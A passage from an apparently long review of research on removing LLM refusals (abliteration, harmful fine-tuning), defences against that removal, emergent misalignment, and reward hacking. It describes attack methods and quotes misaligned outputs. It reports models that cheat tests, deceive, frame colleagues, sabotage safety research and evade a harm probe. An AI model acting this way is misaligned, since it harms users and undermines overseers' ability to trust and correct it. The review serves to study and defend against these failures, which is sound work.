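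The sample answers suggest that these refusals depend less on the opening words. With the direction removed, the retrained Llama model still began cheerfully, as the original did, but then declined. When asked how to steal someone's identity, it opened with "The old 'don't do this' alert!" and gave no instructions.

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, changed the refusals that models are trained on. They suspected that short, uniform refusals leave a concentrated trace in the activations, which makes refusal easy to remove. They had GPT-4o write longer answers to 4,289 harmful requests, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation. They then fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat and two small Qwen2.5 models on these answers mixed with 5,711 ordinary examples.

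Abliteration lowered the original models' refusal rates by 78 to 80 percentage points, to between 14% and 21%. The retrained models' refusal rates fell by at most 9 points and stayed above 90%. However, the retrained Llama's share of coherent answers fell from 100% to 89%, and its MMLU score fell from 46.4% to 41.8%. Abu Shairah and colleagues interpret this as a sign that refusal had become intertwined with the model's other abilities, which would be one kind of depth.

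The experiment has two weaknesses. The judge sorted answers only into safe and unsafe, so some incoherent ones may have counted as refusals. The baseline was the original models, not models that had received the same number of short refusals. The Gemma result from Yu and colleagues shows how much that could matter.

Neither of these studies tested whether the refusals survive harmful fine-tuning. Even the gains against refusal-removing edits may not carry over to other models. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, retrained eight models with each of six published defences and then applied several such edits. On Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights), deleting the refusal direction gave an average harm score of 0.73 with ReFAT and 0.80 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. They used each defence's published default settings, and a later search for better settings improved most defences, so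 ReFAT's poor result may partly reflect settings that didn't suit the model.

Their own defence, INSEP, tries to leave an editor with no clear direction to find. It trains the model to reduce

(harmful average − harmless average)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance),

with all four quantities measured along the refusal direction. In the earlier two-number example, the averages along that direction were 11.4 and 6.4. If both variances are 2, the ratio is 25/4, or 6.25. Moving the averages to within 1 of each other lowers it to 0.25. Other terms in the training keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

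On the same Qwen model, the harm score after deleting the direction was 0.05. INSEP also had the best average across the eight models on a combined measure of safety and usefulness. However, INSEP's designers ran these tests themselves and did not include an attacker who adapts to the defended model. The editor's example requests also largely overlapped with those in INSEP's training data. INSEP may also make monitoring harder, because a monitor that looks for harm recognition along this direction would presumably have less signal to detect.

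A low harm score can be misleading. In the same tests, two small models scored low mainly because they had stopped being useful. One defence brought a Llama model's score down to 0.003, but the model then refused 86% of harmless requests worded to look risky. Another brought a Gemma model's score down to 0.007, but that model answered only 17% of questions directly.

### Preparing the weights for harmful fine-tuning

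Fine-tuning is harder to defend against than deleting a direction, because it can change any of the weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2025) describes a method called TAR. During training, TAR simulates a harmful fine-tune, which changes the weights from θ to θ + Δθ. It then adjusts θ so that the safeguard still works at θ + Δθ, while other training preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

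Tamirisa and colleagues report that safeguards built with their method, TAR, withstand hundreds of fine-tuning steps, whereas Llama 2-Chat lost most of its refusals after four. They applied TAR to refusals and to restricting knowledge useful for building weapons, which doesn't involve reluctance.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, take a different approach with a method called SEAM. They accept that harmful fine-tuning will change the model and try to make the result useless. Let g_a be the gradient of the model's loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient of its loss on ordinary ones. A small fine-tuning step of size η on harmful examples changes the ordinary loss by about

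−η (g_a · g_b).

SEAM trains the model so that its gradients for harmful answers and for ordinary tasks point in opposite directions. Learning to give harmful answers then makes the model worse at other tasks. For example, if the two gradients are g_a = (3, 1) and g_b = (−2, −1), their dot product is −7, so a harmful fine-tuning step with learning rate η raises the ordinary loss by about 7η. SEAM also trains the model away from harmful answers in advance, so that harmful fine-tuning needs more steps and does more damage to the model's other abilities.

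Wang and colleagues tested whether this works for unfamiliar kinds of harm. They prepared Llama 2 (7 billion weights) with harmful examples from seven categories, then fine-tuned it on harmful examples from other categories. In the table, harmfulness is a classifier's average score for the answers, and ability is the average score on four general tests.

| Harmful fine-tune | Harmfulness, undefended | Ability, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
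|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 51.6% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
| Mildest | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| Second | 78.5% | 50.2% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| Third | 79.2% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Fourth | 79.6% | 48.8% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| Strongest | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The undefended model became harmful and kept its abilities. The SEAM model became less capable as the fine-tuning grew stronger, until it scored close to chance on some tests. The zeros in the lower rows are therefore poor evidence of lasting reluctance, because a model that writes gibberish cannot help anyone cause harm. After the mildest fine-tune, the model was still capable, and its harmfulness score was slightly above 10%, a threshold that Wang and colleagues use elsewhere as one sign of a compromised model.

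SEAM looks more like lasting reluctance when only part of the training data is harmful. When a fifth of the examples in an otherwise ordinary dataset were harmful, the undefended model's harmfulness score rose to 76.6% and the SEAM model's to 9.5%. Both models kept their abilities. SEAM models could also learn harmless tasks about as well as the original model. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the method works on very large models, or against someone who designs a fine-tune to avoid the trap.

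### Starting in pretraining

If refusals are fragile because developers add them last, moving some of the safety training into pretraining might help. Developers have tried two versions, which protect against different things.

The first approach is to keep the model from learning dangerous material, which *Deep Ignorance* does by filtering it out of the pretraining text. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, compares safeguards by how many steps of harmful fine-tuning they withstand before the dangerous ability returns. It reports that ordinary refusal training fails within a few steps, TAR lasts for hundreds, and filtering brought the biggest improvement so far.

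Filtering works even if the model has no reluctance. If fine-tuning removed all its refusals, the model would still give poor answers on the filtered subject. But filtering works only when the harm requires unusual knowledge. It can't stop a model from helping someone harass a colleague or read a flatmate's messages, because any model with a general knowledge of everyday life can do that.

The second version tries to instil reluctance early. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) keeps difficult subjects in the training text but rewrites the passages about them. Some rewrites turn a harmful passage into a conversation between a parent and a middle-school-aged child, in which the parent covers the original ideas in safer words and explains why some of them are sensitive. This exposes the model to the information together with reasons for caution, long before any refusal training.

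*Alignment Pretraining* instead adds synthetic text to an existing pretraining mixture. It reports that this gives later safety training a better starting point with little loss of general ability, and presents the method as a complement to that training. A better starting point does not by itself mean that the result will survive harmful fine-tuning.

There is little evidence on whether earlier safety training makes refusal more durable. Young cites a study of a model with 1.7 billion weights, in which the version trained with the full safety-pretraining recipe resisted abliteration best. This fits the idea, but the study covers only one small model and tests abliteration, which edits the model directly, rather than fine-tuning.

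### Why durability claims often fail

The main objection to all these methods is that their success depends heavily on how they are tested. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined several published defences against fine-tuning and warned against relying on such methods in their current state. According to Young, small changes to the details of an attack can reverse the conclusion about a defence.

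This weakness arises because a developer who reports that refusals survive fine-tuning has tried only some fine-tunes, and an attacker needs only one that the developer did not try. The methods above also train against a simulated attack, so a test that resembles the simulation will tend to overstate their durability. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they retested six earlier defences, including TAR. All six resisted mild fine-tuning, but most let harmfulness rise sharply under stronger fine-tuning.

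A defence against fine-tuning may also fail against other kinds of tampering. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2026) reports that tampering which neither TAR nor SEAM targets succeeded 76% of the time against TAR and 80% against SEAM, compared with 93% against an undefended model. Adding training against that tampering lowered the rates to 55% and 64%, but the same training lowered the undefended model's rate to 49%, so the fine-tuning defences contributed nothing to the combined protection. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026), which tests a safety-pretrained model and a self-destructive one, argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete measure, because people who run a model themselves have easier ways to change its behaviour.

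Defenders can reply that a safeguard is worth having if it makes misuse harder, even if a determined expert can still remove it. Tamirisa and colleagues make a modest version of this claim, concluding that progress is possible. The reply is reasonable where misuse really does become harder, but the forum post points out that an attacker may have another AI model to do the engineering. In that case, making removal harder mainly makes it more expensive. Removing the restrictions from GLM-5.3 cost about $1,200, so the price could rise a good deal and still be affordable.

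Qi and colleagues recommend that researchers limit their claims to narrow, well-defined threats they have examined rigorously. By that standard, ReFAT reduces harmful answers after one particular edit in three models, and SEAM makes one family of harmful fine-tunes harder to carry out in models of up to eight billion weights. Neither result shows that a model's reluctance is deep in general.

### Protection during the fine-tune

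Whoever controls the fine-tuning can do better, because the safeguard then acts at every step. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, designed a method called SafeHold for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. The company keeps eight harmful requests and one standard refusal. At each step, the training minimises

customer loss + 0.6 × first-token loss + refusal loss.

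The first-token loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current and original models' probabilities for the first token of the reply. The refusal loss is the average of −log p over every token of the standard refusal.

Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples and tested them on requests for harmful code. Without protection, the models complied with 95.1% of the requests on average. With SafeHold, they complied with 23.1%, though the averages for individual models ranged from about 10% to 39%. The original models had complied with 52.0%, so SafeHold also trained the models to refuse requests they had previously accepted.

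After one harmful fine-tune, Tian and colleagues also looked at 32 requests for which the model still had a probability above 90% of opening with a refusal. In 22 of those cases, it began to refuse and then wrote harmful content. Protecting only the start of the reply worked poorly across the five models. Average compliance was 61.7% with the first-token loss and training on just the first token of the refusal, compared with 23.1% when training on the whole refusal. In an earlier study, keeping the first few tokens fixed had protected Llama 2-Chat well, so how much the opening matters seems to vary with the model and the fine-tune.

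*RefusalGuard* protects the activations instead. It freezes the original weights, trains small modules that modify the activations, and penalizes the part of any modification that lies along the refusal directions. For a single direction r and a modification δ, the penalty is (δ·r)². With r = (0.6, 0.8), the modification (1, 2) has a penalty of 2.2², or 4.84. The modification (4, −3) is larger but has no penalty, because it is perpendicular to r. The model can therefore learn the new task by moving its activations in other directions.

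After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 failed to refuse 68–75% of harmful requests with ordinary LoRA, but only 1–3% with RefusalGuard. In the same tests, RefusalGuard made less difference to the share of answers with the worst harmfulness score, which fell from 66–69% to 21–35%. Many answers that counted as refusals therefore apparently still contained harmful material. Accuracy on school maths problems was also 9 to 10 percentage points lower with RefusalGuard than with LoRA.

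Both methods can protect against accidental loss of the model's reluctance to cause harm, and a company can also use them against dishonest customers if it controls the training. Freezing layers gives weaker protection, and Lee and colleagues recommend it only against accidental contamination.

### Bringing refusals back

A model that has lost its refusals can often regain them. Guo and colleagues restored them with only ten safety examples after a small harmless fine-tune. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (2026) uses the model's own recognition of harm to produce refusals in models that never refused or whose refusal direction has been deleted. A linear probe reads the model's activations as it writes, and training discourages text that the probe scores as harmful. A separate penalty keeps the model's other behaviour close to what it was.

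This largely failed with a fixed probe, because the model learned to shift its activations to the harmless side of the probe's threshold and kept writing harmful answers. When the researchers kept retraining the probe, harmful compliance fell substantially, with a modest loss of usefulness.

The repaired models reinterpreted harmful requests as innocent ones or changed the subject to something harmless, but they did not return to refusing explicitly. A newly trained probe could still separate harmful from harmless requests at every layer, so the repair did not prevent later monitoring.

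*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned model's weights unchanged and attaches a small second network, 3% to 4% of the model's size. This network uses the model's activations to score each request. Requests with a high score are refused, and the fine-tuned model answers the rest as usual. A third network generates the second from the model's average activations on a few sample requests, so a newly fine-tuned model needs no safety training of its own.

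Aliev and colleagues tested HyperSafe on Qwen2 and Llama 3 models fine-tuned for ordinary tasks that the generating network had not seen. The share of harmful answers fell from 19–31% to below 1%, and task accuracy stayed within a point of the fine-tuned models' on average. Accuracy on such tasks is a poor measure of whether the add-on also blocks harmless requests that sound dangerous. HyperSafe is useful to someone who has weakened a model by accident and wants it to refuse again, but the underlying model is still as willing to help with harm as it was before the add-on.

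## Does training on one narrow harm spread to other conduct?

Most of the fine-tunes described so far made models comply with harmful requests, whether or not that was the aim. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, training a model on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it do other harm that nobody asked for. The model often still refuses harmful requests. How far the harm spreads varies widely. In one recent comparison, the same thirteen datasets changed one model drastically and another hardly at all.

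### Insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer didn't mention. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming requests. Its answers on unrelated subjects also changed. When a user wrote "hey I feel bored", it suggested experimenting with old medicines, and when a user asked for its thoughts on AI, it wrote that AI should enslave humans.

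Betley and colleagues measured the change by asking the models eight open-ended questions, none of which requested anything harmful. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* defines a misaligned answer as one that scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes nonsense. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time and the original never did. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50% after the same training, while GPT-3.5 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini showed very little misalignment.

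These rates depend heavily on the questions, and also on the choice of judge. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the 20% rate comes from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained some models on secure code and others on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Neither group became misaligned in a similar way. Insecure code in the training data is therefore not enough to cause the effect in GPT-4o, and it also matters whether the user asked for the code to be insecure.

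Many other kinds of bad data have a similar effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. Each dataset produced more misalignment than insecure code, and subtly wrong answers produced slightly more than absurdly wrong ones. When they mixed correct and incorrect examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. A few bad examples in a large dataset may therefore cause little visible misalignment, although fine-tuning on ten harmful examples can remove many of a model's refusals.

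### Refusals can survive

Betley and colleagues also compared their insecure-code models with models they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models gave harmful answers to innocent questions but typically still refused explicitly harmful requests. The models trained to comply helped with harmful requests but did not become broadly misaligned. The article gives no refusal rates for this comparison, so it does not show how much training on insecure code reduced refusals.

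The two kinds of training data differ in whom the assistant harms. In the data that removes refusals, the assistant gives users the harmful things they ask for, so a model could learn to obey everyone, even when this harms other people. In the insecure-code data, a user asks for working code and the assistant supplies code that could hurt them, so a model could learn to work against its user.

Wang and colleagues also tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request, without the usual examples of refusals. This model scored 7% on their misalignment test because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users, but it was not broadly harmful. Fine-tuning on wrong advice made it about as misaligned as it made the safety-trained GPT-4o.

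Teaching a model to comply can apparently have wider effects in some cases. Wang and colleagues suspect that training the helpful-only model to answer everything caused its narrow problems. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) also cites work by Khursheed and colleagues on reducing emergent misalignment that arose from helpful-only training.

Emergent misalignment can also occur in a model that has had little safety training. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, on insecure code. It answered every question with code, so they rephrased the questions as parts of a small web application. The model then gave misaligned answers at a high rate, while a base model trained on secure code did not. The absolute rates are uncertain, because a malicious line of code can count as both insecure code and a misaligned answer. Still, merely forgetting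 safety training cannot explain the change in this model.

### A harmful persona

The best-known explanation is that narrow training strengthens a harmful character that the model already had. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Training on bad medical advice makes bad advice more probable, and it can do this by shifting the model towards a careless or malicious character. The model then shows that character's other habits too.

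Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation down into a few features, each with its own direction in activation space. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and tested each by adding its direction to the activations.

Wang and colleagues found one feature that controlled misalignment more strongly than the others. It responded mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. The feature was active in every misaligned model they examined. Several of the other influential features concerned sarcasm. When they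 used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning models for wrong answers, some of the models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their chains of thought.

Nadaf tested whether the character exists before the harmful fine-tune. He ran the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on the same answer twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious, so any difference in the activations came from the description. He did this for four unrelated subjects and kept the four main directions of difference in each. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the sets of directions from different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

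He then deleted these persona directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune, which reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Deleting the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is good evidence that the directions can cause broad misalignment in that model. It is weaker evidence about why the bad behaviour spreads, because the deletion also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. If a model doesn't learn to give bad medical advice, that behaviour can't spread. Nadaf also tested only one model.

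Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that different harmful datasets shift a model in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 between the resulting misalignment directions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that this holds generally. In the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3.1, they found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice. But the similarity between the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, about what unrelated directions would give.

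A repair based on one harmful dataset can make a model trained on another more misaligned. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Deleting its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3%, but deleting the direction found in the insecure-code model increased it to 15.3%.

Li and colleagues also argue that a fine-tuned model does not behave like one playing an evil character. They measured how far ordinary user prompts lay from the training data, using the original model's activations and the distance

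1 − cosine similarity.

After fine-tuning, models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answers averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness fell with every increase in distance. In a comparison of four models, the average correlation was −0.75 after fine-tuning, but only −0.08 when the same models were merely instructed to act evil.

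The correlations are between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so individual answers are less predictable than you would expect from a correlation of −0.73. The finding counts against the simpler idea that the model switches to a new character in every conversation, but it doesn't rule out a persona, because fine-tuning could strengthen a character that some prompts bring out more than others.

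Betley and colleagues had already seen signs of the same pattern. They trained GPT-4o only on sequences of numbers that another copy of the model had produced when instructed to be evil. Numbers with bad associations, such as 666, were common in the data. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers most often when the questions had the same format as the training data. Asking the insecure-code models to answer in the form of code also increased misalignment, including in models that had seemed unaffected. Li and colleagues tested the effect of format more directly by converting advice into code and code into advice without changing the content. Every conversion reduced misalignment, by 52.5% on average.

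### The intent behind the data

The control in which users asked for insecure code suggests another explanation. An assistant that hides a flaw in someone's program appears to mean harm, while one that writes flawed code for a security lesson does not. If training makes the model more like whoever would have written the replies, the apparent intent should matter as much as the code. The best current explanation, according to the article's supplement, is a version of this idea in which models infer a malicious intention behind the data and apply it elsewhere.

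This explanation is compatible with the persona account, since signs of bad intent could strengthen a malicious character in the model. But it predicts, more specifically, that training on the same replies should do less damage when the context makes them innocent.

Nadaf's results support this prediction only weakly. For questions unrelated to code, he measured

margin = average log p(misaligned answer) − average log p(aligned answer).

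If the model gives the misaligned answer a probability of 1% and the aligned one 20%, the margin is log(0.01/0.20), or about −3.0. If fine-tuning changes these to 2% and 10%, the margin rises to −1.6, even though the aligned answer is still more likely. The margin can therefore measure changes too small to affect what the model writes.

The first weight update on insecure code raised the margin more than the first update on the same code with an educational purpose, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two shared. An update on harmless chat, adjusted for its size, raised the margin even more than insecure code did. After full training, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the educational models 4.5% to 8.0%, the opposite of the order in GPT-4o.

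A small model may be worse at inferring intent. According to the supplement, such an inference would be surprising in a weak model. If small models are worse at this, intent could explain much of the effect in GPT-4o but little of it in a model with 14 billion weights.

Some data causes misalignment without implying bad intent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones caused some too. Wang and colleagues also found slight misalignment in models trained on harmless text written by people, and those models had become slightly incoherent as well. Part of what researchers measure as emergent misalignment may therefore be general damage from fine-tuning.

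### The broad change may be easier to learn

Neither account fully explains why a model trained on bad financial advice doesn't learn to give bad advice only about money. Training scores only the financial answers, so a model that gives bad advice about everything fits the data just as well as one that limits it to money. The narrow model must also recognise when the subject is money and behave normally when it isn't. Zhang and colleagues cite a second study by Soligo and colleagues (2026), which found that models reach the broad solution much more easily, judging by how efficient and stable each solution is.

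Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice, using different learning-rate schedules to see whether it could learn the bad advice without behaving worse on other subjects. They looked for a schedule that fitted the training data at least as well as another but left the model better behaved elsewhere. With 200 or more test questions, the largest such advantage was 2 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. In general, the better a model fitted the bad advice, the worse it behaved on other subjects. Changing the schedule is not enough to prevent this spread, at least for this model and dataset, but a different training objective might.

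Stopping training early does not seem to help either. Betley and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder every ten steps during training. Models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ first in their coding, then in misalignment at around 40 steps. But the insecure-code models kept improving at their task well after that, so stopping before misalignment appeared would leave a model that had only partly learned the task.

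Activations show more directly how the change spreads. Zhang and colleagues measured how fine-tuning shifted the activations for each training prompt and for unrelated prompts, subtracting the activations before fine-tuning from those afterwards. They then tried to reconstruct the unrelated prompts' shifts using only the main directions in which the training prompts had shifted. For example, if the training prompts shifted only along the first two of three dimensions and an unrelated prompt shifted by (2, 2, 1), the best reconstruction would be (2, 2, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the true shift. With 128 directions from the real models, the similarity was about 0.7 to 0.9.

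Unrelated prompts that already resembled the training prompts in the original model shifted in more similar ways. This fits the distance results of Li and colleagues and suggests that the model changes its response to a whole region of prompts because nothing in the training data limits the change. However, Zhang and colleagues did not make the same comparison for harmless fine-tunes, which might also shift unrelated prompts in shared directions. The shared shifts show how a change can spread but don't explain what makes it harmful.

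Broad misalignment can be easy to reverse as well as easy to learn. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Using the same number of correct health answers, an unrelated subject, reduced the score to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to normal after longer training. The model retrained on health answers was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so training on another subject may suppress the broader misalignment without removing the tendency to write insecure code.

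The three accounts are compatible. The change may spread because the broad solution is easy to learn, the persona could be part of what changes inside the model, and the apparent intent behind the data could affect whether it triggers the spread. Researchers have tested the accounts with different models, datasets and questions, so their relative importance is still unknown.

### Eight models and thirteen datasets

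In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called EMERGE to try to make such results comparable. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, producing 104 models in all. They tested these for eight kinds of misbehaviour: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, made-up facts, and flattery. The benchmark has 3,202 test items, about 400 for each kind.

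The benchmark leaves out any item on the same subject as the training data, such as a request for malware when the model was trained on insecure code. For twelve of the thirteen datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so neither the fine-tuning procedure nor the test prompts can explain most of the effect.

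They scored each kind of misbehaviour by the change in its rate, as a share of the largest increase possible:

shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate).

If deception rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the shift is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. A rise from 0.1 to 0.3 is also 0.2, but the shift is only 0.22, because the rate could have risen by as much as 0.9. A shift of 0 means no change, 1 means the model misbehaves every time, and a negative value means it improved.

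The table gives averages over the thirteen datasets. The overall shift, which Domingues and colleagues call susceptibility, covers all eight kinds of misbehaviour. The last two columns are in percentage points. Ability is the average score on tests of science knowledge, maths and instruction-following.

| Model | Overall shift | Deception | Dangerous content | Change in refusal rate | Change in ability |
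|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | −6.3 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | −4.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 | −2.8 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | +3.8 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 | −1.6 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
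| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.0 | +0.2 |

Deception rose most consistently. It increased in every model, though barely in Qwen3.8, and had the largest shift for nine of the thirteen datasets. The shifts look large because the original models were already deceptive in 46% to 70% of the relevant tests. For example, Gemma 4's shift of 0.425 would be a rise of 17 percentage points if it started at 60%, taking it to 77%.

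Refusal rates changed little after fine-tuning. Both Gemma 3 models refused slightly more often, while their deception scores rose steeply. In Ministral, the shift in dangerous content was 0.643 but refusals fell by only 6.3 points, so many of the new harmful answers must have replaced safe answers that were not refusals. These figures are averages over thirteen datasets, so larger changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. They are still consistent with Betley and colleagues' observation that a model can become much more harmful without refusing much less.

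Some of the harm may come from lost ability. Ministral had the largest overall shift and also lost the most ability, and a less capable model makes up more facts whether or not its reluctance to cause harm has changed. Gemma 3 4B lost nearly as much ability with a much smaller overall shift, so lost ability can't be the whole explanation. Seven of the eight models also gave more incoherent answers, with increases of 0.9 to 26.5 points. The benchmark leaves incoherent answers out of the misbehaviour rates, so for the worst-affected models those rates cover only some of the answers.

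Qwen3.8's rate of misbehaviour rose only from 13.5% to 13.7%, although the training had converged and the LoRA add-ons were active during the tests. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the model's architecture may be the reason. Only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention to carry information between tokens. The other 48 use a different mechanism, which the LoRA add-ons did not change. If that explains the result, the model may not be resistant, and fine-tuning that changed this mechanism could still affect it.

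All these results come from one training run per combination of model and dataset, with one set of LoRA settings. The reported uncertainty covers only the choice of test items, so retraining with a different random seed could change the ranking of models with similar scores.

In the benchmark, training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across the eight models on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used, compared with the 20% they found in GPT-4o. The training still shifted discrimination by 0.18. The eight questions usually track the overall amount of change well, but they can miss which kinds of misbehaviour changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour.

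The EMERGE benchmark also doesn't support a simple link between model size and emergent misalignment. The supplement to the article reports more emergent misalignment in larger and more capable models, including in several other groups' experiments. In EMERGE, the 70-billion-parameter Llama had the second-largest shift, but Qwen3 8B shifted more than Qwen3 32B, and the two newest models shifted least.

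### Cheating in reinforcement learning

Most of the experiments above used training data that researchers had made bad on purpose. Emergent misalignment can also arise by accident in reinforcement learning, when a model learns to earn a high score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, a programming model might make its program exit before any tests run, so that none can fail.

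MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in the company's own training environments became misaligned more broadly. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, the models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research, although nobody had given them examples of any of these behaviours.

Outside researchers have found a weaker and less consistent effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with two Olmo 3 models and two gpt-oss models. In one version, the prompt described the possible cheats and told the models not to use them. The models learned to cheat anyway in most runs, but the most misaligned ones averaged only 4% to 6% across the misalignment tests.

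In another version, they first trained the models on invented documents about the cheats. The two Olmo models then learned to cheat without any hints and scored between 5.7% and 12.8%. Most of this came from a single test in which the model works as a trading assistant and can frame a colleague for breaking the rules. One Olmo model did so 65% of the time, but gave misaligned answers only 2.5% of the time on questions like those of Betley and colleagues. Wang and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in a model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks. It scored zero on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight.

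Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights). They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that honest solutions failed and cheating passed. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

They largely prevented this by stating in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but afterwards it was about as well aligned as models that had never cheated. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same, whereas Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit. This is some of the best evidence for the intent account, because the model learned the same behaviour and only its apparent meaning changed. However, the method may hide some misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that when the method is used with insecure code, prompts related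 to the training context can still bring misalignment out.

Jose and Stastny then used about 56,000 invented documents to try to teach the model, before it learned to cheat, that cheating is acceptable. The model spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores in separate runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. The documents may have strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and bad conduct, even as they changed what it said about cheating. A model's stated opinion of a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how training on that behaviour will affect the rest of its conduct.

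## What else changes in a model that no longer refuses?

Makers of abliterated models usually present the edit as removing only refusals, and some researchers rely on that claim. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a study of the downsides of safety training in different languages, uses abliterated models as stand-ins for models without safety training, assuming that their knowledge and instruction-following stay intact. Results on general exams mostly support this assumption, but a model's habits can change without affecting the abilities that exams test. For example, Llama 3.1's moral judgement got worse when Reblitz-Richardson removed its refusals. Side effects have also appeared in subjects that have little to do with harm, such as share prices.

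### Decisions with nothing to refuse

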